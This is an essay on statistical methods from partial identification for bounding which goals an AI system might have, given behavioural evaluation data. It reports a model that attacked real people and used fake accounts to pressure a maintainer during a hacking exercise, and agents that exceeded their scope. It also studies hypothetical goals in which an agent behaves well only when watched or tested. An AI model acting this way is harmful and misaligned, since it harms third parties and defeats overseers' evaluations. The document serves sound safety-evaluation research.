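# Finite-sample confidence regions for the set of goals an AI system might have

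## Goals as hypotheses and evaluations as samples

A behavioural evaluation of an AI system is a series of test runs in which people record what the system does. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations partly to learn about a system's goals. They may want to know, for instance, whether it stays within its permissions when exceeding them would help it finish a job.

The record of an evaluation leaves two kinds of uncertainty about a system's goals. Sampling uncertainty arises because the runs are few, so the share of them that shows some bad behaviour only estimates how often the behaviour occurs. More runs of the same evaluation would remove this uncertainty. Identification uncertainty would remain after any number of runs, because systems with different goals can behave identically throughout an evaluation and differently afterwards.

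Economists have long worked with this pair of limits in the field of partial identification, which deals with quantities that data can narrow down to a set of values but perhaps not to a single one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces the first such bounds to studies of mismeasured variables in the 1920s and 1930s, and the systematic programme to Charles Manski's work from 1989 on. The field has since produced confidence regions, which are sets of candidate values computed from a sample by a procedure with a known probability of covering the truth. The theorems behind these regions are well established, but their use on the goals of AI systems is not, and nobody appears to have published such a region for a frontier model.

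### One record of behaviour, several goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves, and no number of training levels could distinguish the two goals. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

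That result was evidence against the coin as the agent's goal, but it left more than one candidate. The agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and the researchers needed further experiments before they could prefer "move right" to "move to the wall". Candidates can also differ by degree. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents in a world of apples, monsters and shields that protect against the monsters. The designers wanted the agent to prefer shields to apples only while monsters were around. An agent that always preferred shields also did well in training, and there is a spectrum of goals between those two.

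Similar arguments apply to the motives of large language models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a "behavioral selection model" in which training favours motives that lead to well-rewarded behaviour. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives examples. A system might want reward or influence for its own sake, want influence in order to pursue an unrelated long-term aim, or have picked up a mix of habits that happened to score well. All of these would produce the same behaviour in training but could lead to very different behaviour in deployment. The argument is based on a causal diagram, not an experiment, and the claim of identical behaviour assumes that there is one best-rewarded way of acting and that a system with any of these motives would find it.

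This problem arose in a real evaluation in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026).

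The count is clear enough, but the motive is harder to establish. The model may have thought its targets were part of the simulation and would have left them alone had it known better, or it may be willing to attack real people knowingly if that serves the task. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They also edited the model's summary of earlier events to describe the target plainly as a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, as The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

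### When a goal becomes a testable hypothesis

That last result counts against the mistaken-belief explanation in its plain form, which predicts fewer attacks once the model has read that the target is real. But someone could argue that the model keeps believing the target is simulated whatever it reads. There is some support for this, since the newspaper reports that the model still wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. This version of the explanation predicts no drop in attacks, so the experiment can't refute it.

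*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this kind of stretching has no natural limit. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which expresses what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner exists with p(R) = π, because one can choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Another construction assumes that the agent wants the exact opposite of what it does and always picks the worst option according to its own reward function. The observer in this setting already knows the policy perfectly, so more observation would not help.

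Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help either, because the absurd pairings of planner and reward are among the simplest to write down. They do not fully prove this, and the argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language. They were writing about human preferences, but the theorem does not require the agent to be human.

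A test therefore cannot exclude a goal stated only in words. For example, the statement "the agent cares more about finishing its task than about its instructions" could be true even if the agent never oversteps in a thousand runs, because it may have seen no need to overstep or thought that somebody would notice. The statement also fits an agent that oversteps in all thousand. It becomes testable if it adds that, when a forbidden step would finish the task, the agent takes that step in at least 5% of runs. A long series of such runs without a forbidden step would count against the longer statement.

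A *goal hypothesis* is a candidate account of what the system pursues that is precise enough to imply limits on how often the system acts in certain ways under stated conditions. These limits depend on an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour, and that assumption can be wrong (econometricians call this misspecification). A wide range of permitted rates is easier to defend than a narrow one but rules out less. *Partial Identification in Applied Research* (Ho and Rosen, 2015) describes the same tradeoff in economics, where stronger assumptions add precision but reduce credibility, which Manski named the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

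*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a stricter setup, in which each alignment hypothesis implies one exact probability distribution over all the data an evaluation could produce. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under the evaluation if their distributions are the same, and a hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis shares its distribution. No one can specify an exact distribution for a real system. A range for a single rate is easier to specify, and the same logic of equivalence applies to it.

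### An invented agent and four candidate goals

The following example is invented, including every rate in it. A developer has an agent that carries out office tasks with limited permissions. Some of the tasks would go faster if the agent exceeded them. Testers run it in two *evaluation conditions*, meaning kinds of test situation from which they can draw as many runs as they can afford:

- In condition M the agent is plainly monitored.
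- In condition U the testers have made the situation look unmonitored.

Before testing, the developer writes down four goal hypotheses. The only fact recorded for each run is whether the agent exceeded its authorised scope. A violation rate of at most 0.02 counts as low, and a rate of at least 0.05 counts as high.

| Goal | In words | Rate in M | Rate in U | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
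| A | Stay within scope | Low | Low | Low |
| B | Finish the task at any cost | High | High | High |
| C | As B, unless someone is watching | Low | High | High when unwatched |
| D | As B, unless this could be a test | Low | Low | High |

B, C and D are *hazardous goals*: they stand on a list, fixed before testing, of goals that would make deployment unacceptable.

Published experiments have used conditions like these. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), coding agents worked under the pressure of several failed attempts, and the monitored condition differed only by a sentence telling them that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. One condition in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) instead told agents that they were in a closed sandbox where no researcher observed or recorded them. Goal D exists because a model may not believe such statements.

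Recording each run as yes or no also requires deciding what counts as a violation. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the boundaries of a security assignment when a target, the "flag", lies outside the permitted area. A mechanical check of whether the agent submitted the flag gives 17 violations in 180 runs for Claude Opus 4.8, or 9%. An AI judge that read the full record found 37 more, which raises the rate to 30%. In 6 of those, hard evidence in the log shows that the agent obtained the flag but did not submit it. In the other 31, the judge concluded from its reading of the record that the agent had crossed the boundary without getting the flag. A hypothesis about the violation rate therefore needs a definition of a violation that the tester fixes beforehand. The example assumes that every run is labeled correctly.

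### The identified set

Suppose there were no sampling uncertainty and the testers knew the true rates in M and U exactly. Econometrics usually starts from this assumption. Kline and Tamer (2022) explain in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* that the study of identification concerns what one could learn from data on the whole population, with the shortage of data treated separately.

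The formal definition comes from Canay and Shaikh (2016), in *Practical and Theoretical Advances in Inference for Partially Identified Models*. Let γ be a complete description of the situation, including parts that nobody observes. Each γ implies a distribution P_γ for the observable data. The researcher cares about one feature of γ, written θ(γ). If the data in fact have distribution P, the identified set for θ is

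Θ₀(P) = {θ(γ) : P_γ = P}.

In words: take every complete description that would generate exactly the observed distribution, and collect the values of θ that occur among them.

In the example, γ consists of a goal and three violation rates: p_M and p_U for the two test conditions, and p_D for deployment. The feature θ is the goal. Each run yields a yes or a no, so p_M and p_U determine the distribution of the data, and p_D does not affect it. Let both test rates be zero.

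1. Goal B requires p_M of at least 0.05. No description that contains B matches the data.
2. Goal C allows p_M = 0 but requires p_U of at least 0.05, so it drops out as well.
3. Goal A allows zero in both conditions, together with any p_D from 0 to 0.02.
4. Goal D also allows zero in both conditions, together with any p_D from 0.05 to 1.

The identified set is {A, D}. The testers know everything that these two conditions could ever teach them, and one hazardous goal is still there. For the deployment rate the consequence is stark: it lies either between 0 and 0.02 or anywhere between 0.05 and 1. (The gap in the middle comes from the developer's list of goals. The data have nothing to do with it.)

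High rates in both conditions leave only B in the set, and a low rate in M with a high rate in U leaves only C. A high rate in M with a low rate in U fits none of the four, which would mean that the list or the rates attached to it are wrong.

In Canay and Shaikh's terms, a parameter is *identified*, or *point identified*, if the identified set has a single member for every distribution that the model allows. It is *unidentified* if the set always contains every candidate. In all other cases it is *partially identified*. The agent's goal is partially identified here, since some test rates would settle it and others would not. If the developer had listed only A and D, the goal would be unidentified, because A and D make the same predictions for M and U, so these conditions could never exclude either.

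Identification can fail completely in practice. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies what can be learned about the share of items in a class when language models classify the items and the true labels are hidden. If nothing restricts the models' errors, including how they depend on one another, every share from 0 to 1 is consistent with the models' reports. Asking more models, or the same one repeatedly, does not narrow this range, but scores calibrated against outside evidence do. This limit is a serious concern for evaluations in which AI judges label violations, because the violation rate is a share of this kind.

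An identified set is *sharp* if every member is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Canay and Shaikh's definition guarantees this, and steps 3 and 4 confirm it for {A, D} by giving rates that fit. Kline and Tamer use "identified set" more loosely, for any set whose exterior can be validly ruled out, and call a set that is known to be too large an outer identified set. A tester who had results from both conditions but used only those from M would get {A, C, D}, which is an outer set because the other results would have removed C. If M were the only condition anyone had run, {A, C, D} would be sharp.

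Outer sets are often easier to derive than sharp sets, as Molinari notes, and they are enough to answer some questions. For example, if an outer set contains no hazardous goal, neither does the sharp set inside it, though a fuller analysis might still rule out a hazardous goal that the outer set does contain.

### What changes with a finite sample

Real testers see counts and have to infer rates from them. The standard tool is a *null hypothesis*, a claim that testers keep unless the data would be too surprising if it were true. For example, they could use AISI's figures to test the null hypothesis that Mythos 5 had a true violation rate of at most 0.02 in that exercise. If the 43 runs were independent, the chance of 9 or more violations under this hypothesis would be less than one in a million, so testers would reject it. The effect is large enough that 43 runs are sufficient.

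The tester decides how surprising a result must be to reject a hypothesis by choosing α, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. A common value is 0.05. Canay and Shaikh give each candidate θ its own null hypothesis, H_θ, that θ belongs to the identified set. The researcher tests every candidate at level α, and those that are not rejected form a *confidence region*. Each member of the identified set then has a probability of at least 1−α of being kept, and this includes the true goal if it is on the list. This probability describes the procedure over many imagined repetitions of the evaluation. It is not the probability that the true goal lies in the region that one evaluation produced.

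If the testers make 30 independent runs of the invented agent in each condition and see no violations, the four tests give the following results at α = 0.05.

Under B the violation rate is at least 0.05 in both conditions, so the chance of 60 clean runs is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. That is below α, so the testers can reject B.

Only the 30 runs in U are informative about C, since C predicts good behaviour in M. If the rate of bad behaviour in U is 0.05, the lowest that C allows, the chance of 30 clean runs is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. A tester who rejected C on this evidence would therefore be wrong up to about 21% of the time when C is true. C stays in the confidence region, as do A and D, for which a clean record is the best possible result.

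The confidence region is {A, C, D}, one goal larger than the identified set. Enough further clean runs in U would remove C but not D, because D makes the same prediction as A for every run in either condition.

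## Covering the true value or the whole set: Imbens–Manski intervals

Separate tests at α = 0.05, like those for the invented agent, keep any one member of the identified set in the region at least 95% of the time. The whole set may be in the region less than 95% of the time, because the tests can wrongly reject different members in different samples. Researchers have to decide whether they want the 95% guarantee for each member or for the whole set. When the unknown is a violation rate that could lie anywhere in an interval, this choice changes the numbers they report.

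### Two kinds of coverage

Write R_n for the confidence region that a procedure produces from n runs and, as before, Θ₀(P) for the identified set.

- *Point coverage* means that P{θ ∈ R_n} ≥ 1−α for every θ in Θ₀(P) and every distribution P that the model allows.
- *Set coverage* means that P{Θ₀(P) ⊆ R_n} ≥ 1−α for every such P.

Canay and Shaikh require, in both cases, that the lowest coverage probability over all these distributions be at least 1−α in the limit as n grows. If the identified set has a single member, the two requirements are the same and describe an ordinary confidence region.

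Earlier researchers had built intervals that cover the whole identified set. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed intervals that need only cover the true value. Their Lemma 1 states that an interval covers the true value at least as often as it covers the whole identified set. This holds because the true θ is a member of Θ₀(P), so an interval that contains all of Θ₀(P) also contains θ. Imbens and Manski prove this for intervals, but the argument works for a region of any shape, including a list of goals.

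A region that covers the true value 95% of the time can cover the whole set less often. Suppose the identified set has two members, and the region misses each in 5% of samples but never misses both in the same sample. The region then contains the true value 95% of the time but the whole set only 90% of the time.

Building the region from separate tests at level α is enough for point coverage. Set coverage fails if any member of the set is missing, so the tests must keep the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false rejection, at or below α. With k true hypotheses, each tested at level α, this rate can be as high as kα. Testing each at level α/k keeps it at or below α but leaves more wrong candidates in the region, and this correction doesn't work for an interval with infinitely many values.

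Romano and Shaikh (2010), in *Inference for the Identified Set in Partially Identified Econometric Models*, developed methods that are practical for a much wider class of problems. Molinari notes that they use a step-down procedure for set coverage. In the first round, the researcher rejects the worst-fitting candidates, using a cutoff strict enough to protect every candidate. Each later round needs to protect only the remaining candidates, so its cutoff can be less strict and may reject more of them. The procedure stops when a round rejects nothing.

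For the invented agent, the stronger guarantee does not require a larger region. Goals A and D imply the same limits on the violation rates in both test conditions, so a tester who applies the same test to both goals will reject both or neither. The region therefore contains the whole set {A, D} as often as it contains A. Set coverage requires a larger region than point coverage when different sampling errors remove different members, as with an interval, where one unlucky sample might cut off the low end and another the high end.

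### The case for each

Canay and Shaikh credit Imbens and Manski with the argument that point coverage is usually more interesting than set coverage, because the identified set contains only one true value. An agent, for example, has one actual violation rate in a given condition. A region that has to cover only this rate can leave out others that fit the data equally well, so it can usually be smaller. In their 2004 paper, Imbens and Manski say only that the choice depends on the application.

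In *Set Coverage and Robust Policy*, Henry and Onatski (2011) describe an application where they think point coverage is clearly undesirable. A planner knows that half the population is male and that half is talented, but not how talent is related to gender. Two models remain, one in which all the talented people are men and one in which they are all women. The planner can offer an education to men only, to women only or to everyone. Each offer to a talented person brings a benefit of B. Each offer to an untalented person brings a loss of B, as does each talented person who gets no offer.

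Averaged over the population, an offer to everyone has a payoff of zero under both models. An offer to men only has a payoff of B/2 if the talented people are men and −B if they are women, and the reverse is true of an offer to women only. If both models are in the confidence region, a planner who wants the best worst-case payoff will therefore make the offer to everyone.

Now suppose that sampling error removes the model in which the talented people are men. The planner offers the education to women only and expects a gain of B/2, although a model that fits the population data implies a loss of B. Point coverage allows each model to be missing from the region with probability α, so the chance that at least one is missing can be as high as 2α. Set coverage keeps that chance at or below α. Henry and Onatski say they contrived the example for simplicity, but the same problem can affect anyone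 who plans for the worst case in a region.

Their conclusion depends on judging an action by its worst result over the whole identified set, whichever model is true. Suppose we care instead about the actual result, and the talented people are men. If the region wrongly drops the other model, the planner makes the offer to men only and gains B/2. The planner actually loses only when the region drops the true model, and point coverage already limits the chance of that to α. Point coverage is therefore enough for a guarantee about what will actually happen, but a guarantee about every model that fits the data requires set coverage. A developer who wants to say that no hazardous goal fits the evidence has to choose between the same two guarantees.

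### An evaluation with unscored runs

Imbens and Manski's leading example is estimating an average when some of the data are missing. Evaluations often have this problem, because logs break off or a judge cannot decide what happened. In an invented example, testers make N = 1,000 independent runs in one condition. They score 950 of them, of which 19 are violations, and the outcomes of the other 50 are unknown.

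If none of the unscored runs contained a violation, the violation rate in the sample would be 19/1,000, or 0.019. If all of them did, it would be 69/1,000, or 0.069. The same reasoning gives the identified set. Let Y be 1 if a run contains a violation and 0 if not, and let Z be 1 if the testers can score it and 0 if not. The true rate θ is the average of Y over all possible runs, written E[Y], and it must satisfy

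E[YZ] ≤ θ ≤ E[YZ] + P(Z = 0).

The left side, θ_l, is the share of runs that testers score as violations. The right side, θ_u, adds the share that they cannot score. The distance between these bounds is Δ = θ_u − θ_l. The estimates of θ_l and θ_u are 0.019 and 0.069.

The violation rate could easily differ between the 50 unscored runs and the scored ones, for example if the judge tends to leave long, tangled records unscored and those are the ones in which the agent oversteps. Dropping the 50 runs and reporting 19 violations out of 950 assumes that the two rates are the same. Under this assumption, the estimated rate is 0.02, with an ordinary 95% interval from about 0.011 to 0.029. This would exclude every high rate under the invented agent's rules, which count 0.05 or more as high.

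Both bounds are shares of runs, so their sampling errors are easy to estimate. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome with probability p is √(p(1−p)). For the lower bound this gives σ_l = √(0.019 × 0.981), or about 0.137, and for the upper bound σ_u = √(0.069 × 0.931), or about 0.253. Dividing by √1,000 turns these into standard errors, which measure the typical sampling error of the two estimates: 0.0043 and 0.0080. A confidence interval then extends the estimated bounds outwards by some multiple c of their standard errors:

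[θ̂_l − c·σ_l/√N, θ̂_u + c·σ_u/√N].

(The hats mark estimates. In practice, σ_l and σ_u are estimates too.) What remains is the choice of c.

An interval meant to cover the whole set fails if its lower end is above θ_l or its upper end is below θ_u. To keep the total chance of failure at 5%, testers can allow a 2.5% chance of each error. For a normal distribution, this gives c = 1.96 and an interval from about 0.011 to 0.085.

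**For the true rate.** Suppose the true rate is 0.069, the top of the identified set. The upper end of the interval might fall below it. The lower end could rise above it only if the testers overestimated the lower bound by more than 0.05, which is over eleven standard errors and practically impossible. The whole 5% chance of error can therefore go to the upper end, and c = 1.645 is enough. The same argument works in reverse if the true rate is at the bottom of the set, and if it is in the middle, neither error is likely. The testers do not know where the true rate lies, so they use 1.645 at both ends, which gives an interval from about 0.012 to 0.082.

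The interval for the true rate is only a little shorter than the one for the whole set, because most of its length comes from the 50 unscored runs. Both intervals contain low and high rates. Ten times as many runs, with the same shares of violations and unscored runs, would narrow the interval for the true rate only to about 0.017 to 0.073. Scoring some of the unscored runs would help more. If the testers scored 30 of the 50 and found no violations, the upper end would drop to about 0.049, just below the threshold for a high rate.

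### When the set is narrow

The argument for 1.645 depends on the two bounds being far apart compared with their standard errors. If nearly every run has a score, the bounds almost coincide, so the true rate is close to both and the interval can miss it on either side.

To see how much this matters, suppose for simplicity that both bounds have the same standard deviation σ, and that the true rate is at the lower bound. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The lower end of the interval is too high with probability Φ(−c). The upper end is too low with probability Φ(−c − √N·Δ/σ). The two errors cannot happen together, because the estimated lower bound never exceeds the estimated upper one. The probability of covering the true rate is therefore

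1 − Φ(−c) − Φ(−c − √N·Δ/σ) = Φ(c + √N·Δ/σ) − Φ(−c).

If Δ is large, the first term on the right is almost 1, and with c = 1.645 the coverage is 95%. If Δ shrinks to zero, the coverage falls to Φ(1.645) − Φ(−1.645), which is 90%. In general it falls from 1−α towards 1−2α. (Imbens and Manski write α for the coverage probability itself, so the same limit appears in their paper as 2α−1.)

More runs do not fully solve this problem. For any fixed Δ above zero, coverage approaches 95% as N grows, but at any fixed N, coverage is close to 90% when Δ is small enough. The interval therefore lacks *uniform validity*, meaning that it is valid in the limit for each distribution but not valid for all of them at any one sample size. Canay and Shaikh point out that assuming a minimum width for the identified set helps little, because the number of runs needed for a good approximation grows without limit as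 that minimum shrinks. The assumption would also be odd in an evaluation, because testers try to score every run and would have to guarantee that some go unscored.

Using c = 1.645 when scores are missing can also produce the absurd result that losing data shortens the interval. Suppose the testers score all 1,000 runs and find 19 violations. The ordinary 95% interval uses c = 1.96 and has a length of 0.0169. If they lose the score of one non-violating run and switch to c = 1.645, the length falls to 0.0154.

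Imbens and Manski's correction lets c depend on how wide the set appears to be. In the notation of Bugni, Obradović and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power Properties of Inference for Parameters with Interval Identified Sets*, c is the solution of

Φ(c + √N·Δ̂/max(σ̂_l, σ̂_u)) − Φ(−c) = 1−α.

This is the coverage formula from above with estimates in place of the unknown quantities and the larger of the two standard deviations in place of σ. Solving it for c gives the intended coverage at the ends of the identified set. Imbens and Manski show that coverage is lowest there, so values in between are covered at least as often. There is no closed formula for c, but a computer can find it quickly. For 95% coverage, c lies between 1.645 for a very wide set and 1.96 for a single point.

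With one unscored run and 19 violations among the rest, the estimated bounds are 0.019 and 0.020. The larger standard deviation is √(0.020 × 0.980) = 0.14, so √N·Δ̂/0.14 is about 0.226. Trying c = 1.86 gives Φ(2.086) − Φ(−1.86), or 0.9815 − 0.0314, which is 0.950 as required. The interval is now 0.0173 long, slightly longer than when every run is scored, as it should be.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of unscored runs, always with 19 violations among the scored ones. The third column gives the approximate coverage at the ends of the set if testers use 1.645 for every row, assuming the estimates equal the true values.

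| Unscored runs out of 1,000 | Estimated bounds | Coverage with c = 1.645 | Corrected c | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 to 0.019 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 0.0105 to 0.0275 |
| 1 | 0.019 to 0.020 | 91.9% | 1.86 | 0.0110 to 0.0282 |
| 5 | 0.019 to 0.024 | 94.6% | 1.68 | 0.0118 to 0.0321 |
| 10 | 0.019 to 0.029 | 95.0% | 1.65 | 0.0119 to 0.0377 |
| 50 | 0.019 to 0.069 | 95.0% | 1.645 | 0.0119 to 0.0822 |

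With ten unscored runs, the correction is almost zero. It matters most in nearly complete evaluations, where testers might think they can ignore the missing scores.

### Stoye's objection and repair

The corrected c uses an estimate Δ̂ of the width Δ, which has its own sampling error. In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2007, published in *Econometrica* in 2009), Stoye found that Imbens and Manski's proof implicitly assumes an unusually precise estimate. Ordinary estimates have errors of roughly 1/√N, but the proof needs the error in Δ̂ to become much smaller than that when the true width is close to zero, a property statisticians call superefficiency. If the true width is exactly zero, researchers must in effect be able to learn this for certain from a large sample.

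Missing data meet this condition, so the Imbens–Manski interval is valid for the unscored runs. If an evaluation never leaves a run unscored, the share of unscored runs in the sample is exactly zero. If one run in a thousand goes unscored on average, the standard error of that share in 1,000 runs is about 0.001, compared with 0.0043 for the share of violations in the example.

It may fail when the two bounds come from different data. Testers might assume, for instance, that the violation rate in deployment lies between the rate under monitoring and the rate without it, and estimate each of those two rates from a separate set of 500 runs. If both true rates are 0.02, the identified set is a single point, but the estimated width has a standard error of about 0.009, larger than that of either bound. The estimated lower bound would exceed the estimated upper bound in a little under half of such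 evaluations.

Stoye proposed an interval for such cases. When the estimated width falls below a threshold, his method replaces it with zero, which guards against errors on both sides. The threshold must shrink as N grows, but more slowly than 1/√N. The method uses the adjusted width only to choose the multipliers and still builds the interval from the original estimates. It calculates a separate multiplier for each end to account for the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. The interval can be wider than necessary, and the user has to pick the threshold. A lower threshold reduces the unnecessary width but makes the guarantee less dependable.

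This interval can also be empty if the estimated lower bound is too far above the estimated upper bound. Stoye treats an empty interval as a rejection of the assumption that the true lower bound is no higher than the true upper bound. In the monitoring example, it would suggest that the agent oversteps more often when somebody is watching, contrary to what the testers assumed. Stoye later designed an interval that is never empty, in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020).

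Neither of Stoye's alternatives for the general case improves on the original Imbens–Manski interval when the estimated bounds are always in the right order, as they are with unscored runs. Bugni and colleagues found that, under this condition, the original is at least as powerful as both alternatives, meaning that it excludes values outside the identified set at least as well. They also found that a more precise estimate of the bounds can make the alternatives less powerful, but never the original. A tester with missing scores can therefore use the simplest formula, but a tester whose bounds come from separate samples cannot rely on this result.

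### Several rates at once

Evaluations usually have more than one condition. If testers compute a separate 95% interval for each of two violation rates, the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate can be as high as 10%. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Frandsen and Pond, 2025) extends the method of Imbens, Manski and Stoye to several unknown numbers. It gives a rectangular region, with one interval per number, that contains all the true values together with the chosen probability. The method requires approximately normal estimates of each number's upper and lower bounds. Goal C makes a claim about the invented agent's violation rates in both conditions M and U, so a test of it could use such a region, even if both conditions had unscored runs.

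The unknown may also be a whole curve, such as the violation rate at every possible length of task. Imai and Okamoto (2026), in *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters*, construct a band that contains the entire curve with the chosen probability. To find how wide the band must be, their multiplier bootstrap repeatedly gives the observations random weights and recalculates the largest error along the curve. At each point, the true curve could be at the upper or the lower bound, and the calculation has to allow for the worst combination. This takes a lot of computation, and they are still working on versions that need less. Their paper gives proofs but does not yet include simulations of how well the band performs with realistic amounts of data.

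### A clean record

All these intervals rely on the estimates being approximately normal, and the Imbens–Manski proof also assumes that the variances of the estimated bounds stay above some positive number. A yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1−p), which goes to zero as violations become rare, so the assumption fails for the very low violation rates that developers hope to find.

The failure is most obvious when testers score every run and see no violations. Both estimated bounds are then zero, and so are both estimated standard deviations. The equation for c requires dividing by zero, but no value of c would help, because any multiple of a zero standard error is zero. The interval is just the point 0, as if the testers had proved that the agent never commits a violation.

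For the invented agent, this would happen after the 30 clean runs in condition U. An interval of [0, 0] excludes every rate from 0.05 up, so a tester who trusted it would reject goal C. Yet a true rate of 0.05 produces 30 clean runs about 21% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval would miss the true rate at least that often. At a true rate of 0.001, all 30 runs are clean about 97% of the time, so the interval contains the true rate in only about 3% of evaluations. More runs do not solve the problem, because for any number of runs, some rates are so low that a clean record is almost certain. Exact binomial bounds avoid the problem because they use the probability of the observed count directly and need no standard error.

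## Confidence sets built from a criterion function

An interval suits a single unknown rate, but a goal hypothesis may limit several rates at once, and a list of goals has no lower and upper ends to extend. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2006) developed a method that handles both problems in *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models*. Each candidate gets a score for how badly it conflicts with the data, and the confidence region contains every candidate whose score is below a cutoff. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the cutoff.

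### From goals to inequalities

A *moment inequality* is a condition that a population average must satisfy if a hypothesis is true. For the invented agent, let Y_M and Y_U be 1 if a run in condition M or U contains a violation and 0 if not, so that their averages are the violation rates. Goal C, under which the agent oversteps unless someone is watching, requires a rate of at most 0.02 in M and at least 0.05 in U:

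E[Y_M − 0.02] ≤ 0 and E[0.05 − Y_U] ≤ 0.

Goals A and D both require E[Y_M − 0.02] ≤ 0 and E[Y_U − 0.02] ≤ 0. Goal B requires E[0.05 − Y_M] ≤ 0 and E[0.05 − Y_U] ≤ 0.

Economists often derive their inequalities from an assumption about choice. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, a firm picks one of two actions. If it maximises expected profit given what it knows, the action it chose must have offered at least as much expected profit as the other, so the rejected action's profit minus the chosen action's profit cannot be positive on average. Each candidate profit function implies its own version of this inequality, and the data may rule out some candidates. One could treat an AI agent's goal the same way, with a candidate payoff in place of profit, but would have to assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

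Write m_j(θ) for the expression inside the j-th average when the candidate is θ. The *criterion function* is

Q(θ) = Σ_j w_j · max{E[m_j(θ)], 0}²,

where the w_j are positive weights. An inequality that holds adds nothing to the sum, and one that fails adds the square of the excess. The identified set therefore consists of the candidates with Q(θ) = 0. If both true violation rates are zero and all weights are 1, Q is 0 for A and D, 0.0025 for C and 0.005 for B. This gives {A, D}, as before.

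The sample version, Q_n, uses sample averages. Suppose the testers make 500 independent runs in each condition and find 2 violations in M and 18 in U. The estimated rates are 0.004 in M and 0.036 in U. The rate in U falls between "low" and "high", so none of the four goals fits the sample perfectly. The excess is 0.014 for C and 0.016 for A and D. A region that included only goals with Q_n = 0 would be empty, even though sampling error could produce an excess of this size.

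### A cutoff that covers the whole set

Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore use the *level set*

R_n(c) = {θ : n·Q_n(θ) ≤ c}.

The factor n keeps the scores on a stable scale. For a member of the identified set, the error in each average is roughly 1/√n, so its square is roughly 1/n.

The level set contains the whole identified set exactly when the highest score of any member is at most c. For set coverage, the right cutoff is thus the 1−α quantile of that highest score, meaning the value it stays at or below with probability 1−α. The tester knows neither the distribution of the score nor the identified set over which to take the maximum. *Subsampling*, which uses small random portions of the data as stand-ins for fresh samples, can deal with both problems:

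1. Pick a starting cutoff and add ln n to it. The candidates with scores below this total form a deliberately generous estimate of the identified set.
2. Draw many subsamples of b runs, with b much smaller than n. In each one, recompute the criterion and record the highest value of b·Q_b(θ) among the candidates in the estimated set.
3. Take the 1−α quantile of the recorded values as the new cutoff c.
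4. If desired, estimate the identified set again with the new cutoff plus ln n, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Report R_n(c).

As n and b grow and b/n goes to zero, the region's probability of covering the whole identified set approaches 1−α or more. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, one or two rounds with subsamples of 300 and 400 gave good coverage in samples of 1,000 and 2,000.

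The method also reproduces an interval from the example with 50 unscored runs. The inequalities there are θ_l ≤ θ ≤ θ_u, where θ is the true rate. If the weights are the inverses of the variances, the level set extends each estimated bound outwards by √c standard errors. With the large-sample cutoff for covering the whole set, √c is about 1.96, so the interval is again 0.011 to 0.085.

Inverse-variance weights give scores of about 2.8 for goal C, 3.7 for A and D, and 268 for B. Chernozhukov and colleagues took their starting cutoff from a chi-square distribution, which here gives 6.0. Adding ln 500, or 6.2, raises the cutoff to 12.2 and leaves A, C and D in the estimated set. With subsamples of 100 runs per condition, step 3 gives a cutoff of about 16, and the final region is {A, C, D}. The cutoff is this high because violations are rare. About 9% of the subsamples contain at most one of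 the 18 violations in U, and goal C gets a score of 16 when a subsample contains just one.

### Testing one goal at a time

A tester who needs only point coverage can give each goal its own cutoff. Chernozhukov and colleagues do this by testing for each θ separately whether Q(θ) = 0. They keep θ if its score is at most the smaller of the 1−α quantile for that θ and the whole-set cutoff, so the resulting region is never larger than the one for the whole set.

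Researchers have proposed several test statistics for this purpose. Two common ones start from the standardised excess of each inequality,

t_j = √n · m̄_j(θ)/σ̂_j,

where m̄_j(θ) is the sample average of m_j(θ) and σ̂_j is its estimated standard deviation. A positive t_j means that the sample violates the inequality.

- The *sum-of-squares statistic* adds up max{t_j, 0}² over all inequalities. It equals n·Q_n(θ) with inverse-variance weights.
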